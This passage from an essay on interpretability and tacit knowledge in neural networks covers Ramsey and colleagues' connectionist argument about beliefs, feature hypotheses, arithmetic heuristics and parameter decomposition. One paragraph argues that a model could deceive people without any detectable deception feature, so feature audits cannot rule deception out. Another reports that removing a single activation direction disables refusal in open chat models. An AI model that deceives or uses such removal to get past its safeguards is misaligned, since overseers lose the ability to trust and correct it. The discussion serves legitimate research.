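Four of the propositions show why the network needs its hidden units:

| | have legs | have scales |
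|---|---|---|
| Dogs | True | False |
| Fish | False | True |

No weighted sum of the inputs can separate the true propositions from the false ones, for the same reason that none can pick out things that are either red and round or blue and square. The hidden units must therefore combine information about the animal with information about the property.

The propositions also share connections. "Dogs have fur" turns on all six of the input units that "Dogs have fins" turns on, so no input connection is used only for the false proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its representation of one particular proposition, because many weights contribute to every answer and each weight contributes to many answers.

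They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no identifiable part held the extra proposition. Both networks encoded that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find no shared property, in connectionist terms, that would make this a single kind of state. They argued that if human memory works this way, beliefs as we ordinarily think of them don't exist, but they did not claim that memory does work this way.

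One reply is that the belief is the pattern of hidden activations. When the first network received "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units produced the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), a separate state for that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but an activation pattern exists only while the network processes its input, and a network can have only one at a time.

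Another reply is that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that these dispositions last, but objected that they aren't separate causes. The same weights produce every pattern, so we can't say that the disposition for one proposition affected the network's response to another.

Ramsey and colleagues claimed that networks like theirs are incompatible with our ordinary idea of belief. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* distinguishes this stronger claim from a simpler argument, that there are no beliefs because connectionism fails to support our ordinary idea of them. The simpler argument doesn't work, because quantum physics also fails to support our ordinary idea of objects, and that doesn't show that there are no tables or chairs.

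The activation reply is stronger for today's language models than for a network with four hidden units. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two routes from Dallas to Austin, one through Texas and one direct, much as Clouseau had two grounds for his conclusion. Researchers can test how much a route contributes on a particular prompt by suppressing or replacing features. It is therefore meaningful to ask which information the model used on that prompt, although these tests don't show that each fact has its own place in the weights.

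Ramsey and colleagues conceded that someone might yet find a hidden code in their networks, and that this would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor uses such a code. It can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system can still delete that sentence and leave the others intact.

### Opacity at both extremes

Minsky considered opacity the most serious limitation of connectionist networks, because other systems can't access the knowledge in a network's weights. He thought opacity gets worse as representations become more distributed. It also makes learning harder, since a system can't easily credit or improve on a successful idea that has no separate form. He expected networks to stop improving beyond some size unless they could turn their knowledge into clear representations of new concepts.

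Networks have since grown far larger and kept improving. This could mean that Minsky was wrong about the need for clear representations, or that training produces them. The features researchers have found in language models somewhat support the second explanation.

Minsky also argued that a representation can be too discrete. Take the condition that at least two of A, B, C and D are true. Written as a list of sufficient combinations, it becomes

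AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD

Each term is clear, but none contains the idea of counting to two. For "at least 10 of 20", the list would have 184,756 terms. Minsky argues that both extremes lose intermediate concepts because their elements are too large or too small to correspond to meaningful parts. The network with 336 units for knight's moves has this problem, although its code is entirely local.

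### Would a complete list of features describe a network?

Smith criticized a view he called the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the strong linear representation hypothesis with the claim that each feature direction has a single meaning people can understand. If both claims are true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe what a network computes.

He doubted this partly because of Dennett's regress. Saying that a network recognises Arabic with an "Arabic feature" only begins to explain how it does so. The feature might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar, which would be much harder to explain. The network has to compute the feature somehow, and that computation needn't consist entirely of other meaningful features. Smith suggested that circuits may come first, with features sometimes appearing as a by-product.

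Some useful variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a procedure ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Researchers who interpret features by looking at the texts that activate them could easily misunderstand a feature that acts as a counter. Using an autoencoder with more features wouldn't necessarily help, because with enough features it could learn one for every example in its training data.

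This matters for a proposal to check that a model is safe by listing all its features and looking for dangerous ones. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to maximise its descendants, because many of its separate behaviours tend to have that effect, but nothing in it represents the goal. A model could likewise pursue a goal or deceive people without having a feature for doing so. Finding a feature for deception would still be useful, and Smith didn't dispute that, but he argued that failing to find one in the list can't guarantee that the model won't deceive anyone.

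In a later review, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. He thought the regress refuted any version in which every feature has a clear meaning. He found it easier to defend the weaker claim that networks compute with linear features, whether or not those features have clear meanings, but he remained sceptical of it. He still valued sparse autoencoders as tools for exploration.

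The regress shows that a list of features is not enough to explain a network, but a defender of such lists could add the rules by which features produce one another. Attribution graphs are meant to supply these rules. It is then an open question whether people can understand the rules and whether the rules leave out anything important.

There is also considerable evidence that networks represent important variables explicitly. The Othello network represents whose piece is on each square, and replacing Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California changes the capital it gives. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in 13 open chat models. In each, removing a single direction from the activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

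Making such variables explicit is useful when many later computations need them. Computing once whether a request is harmful takes less work than computing it again for every word of the reply. Explicit representation is less useful for knowledge that the network uses in only one place. However, methods that look for explicit variables will mostly find explicit variables, so we can't infer from their successes what proportion of a model's knowledge is explicit.

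### Arithmetic by many small rules

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that several language models, including GPT-J and Llama3-8B, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics." They found that a small set of neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as an operand within a certain range, and promotes the answers that fit the pattern.

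Suppose a model has to add 47 and 25. One neuron adds a point to every answer from 60 to 79, another to every answer from 70 to 89, and a third to every answer that ends in 2. Only 72 gets three points. None of the neurons adds the numbers, but together they give the right answer. The two paths that Claude used for 36 + 59 work in a similar way.

To test their account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off neurons of a given type. Accuracy fell much more on problems that fit the neurons' pattern than on others. They also found that the heuristics were the main source of accuracy from early in training. On this evidence, the models' ability to add looks tacit, because it comes from many partial rules, none of which is the rule for addition.

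Later work makes this less certain. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that GPT-J and two other models represent numbers on a helix. They proposed that the models add by combining the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum. They could also predict the inputs to individual neurons fairly well from the helices. So neurons that look like separate heuristics when examined one at a time can look like parts of a single computation when described with the right variables.

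### Taking the weights apart

Sparse autoencoders decompose activations, but lasting knowledge is in the weights. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves into parts:

W = P₁ + P₂ + …

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a version of this method in early 2025. The parts must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. In the smallest example of superposition, h = x₁ − x₂, the weights (1, −1) split into (1, 0) and (0, −1). If only the first feature is active, removing the second part doesn't change h.

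Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose parts they thought they knew. The method separated features in superposition, identified computations spread over more than one layer, and found a part for each input in the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs. Later work traced that network's apparent computation in superposition to an unintended mixing of its inputs, so the last result needs careful interpretation. The method also required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings.

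Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published a more practical version later that year. For each input *x*, it estimates the importance *gᵢ* of each part, between 0 and 1, and then runs the network with altered weights:

W′ = m₁P₁ + m₂P₂ + …

Each *mᵢ* is a random number between *gᵢ* and 1. The training objective is to keep the output the same while making the importances *gᵢ* as small as possible. Removing some or all of a part with an importance of 0 should therefore barely change the output. This version recovered the known parts of small networks more accurately than the first and worked on slightly larger ones. In late 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended it to transformers. They recovered the expected two steps of a small induction circuit and found parts of GPT-2 small related to golf and basketball.

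Researchers could use these methods to search for the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely. An importance of 0 makes precise the claim that a piece of knowledge played no role on a particular occasion. If one part of Ramsey and colleagues' first network affected only its answer to "Dogs have fur", that proposition would have a separate place after all. But the network correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true, although it wasn't trained on that proposition. That answer probably came from parts it used for other facts about cats and dogs, so we shouldn't expect every belief to have its own part.

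### Tacit, or not yet found?

Failing to find a variable in a network is poor evidence that it isn't there. The first probes of the Othello network did badly because they looked for a piece's colour instead of whether it belonged to the player about to move. To show that knowledge is tacit, researchers need to explain how the network produces the behaviour without representing that knowledge, and check that the explanation is complete.

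The two knight networks show what such evidence could look like. In the network with 336 units, removing one unit removes one move and leaves the other 335 unchanged. If researchers identified all the units and showed that these units fully explain the network's answers, they would have good evidence that no part of the network contains the general rule. In the other network, changing one number changes every move. A small change that alters all instances of a rule consistently, without affecting much else, is therefore evidence that a distinct part of the network represents the rule.

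Researchers must decide beforehand what counts as a part and how small the change has to be. With an unrestricted map, they could construct a variable for the knight's rule in either network, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests. The account must also leave little unexplained, because the unexplained part could contain the variable that seems to be missing. The error terms in attribution graphs therefore make it hard to show that a language model does not represent a particular goal.

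Retraining provides weaker evidence. If researchers teach a network the three-by-one knight's move on a few squares and it then applies the new rule on every square, it probably has some shared machinery for the rule. But overlapping patterns can also spread a change, as they did when what the network learned about chimpanzees spread to gorillas.

To explain a tendency like bringing the queen out early, researchers should also vary the environment. Suppose the program brings its queen out early only against opponents who try to draw it out. Part of the explanation is then how the opponents play, and a complete list of the program's internal states would not include that.
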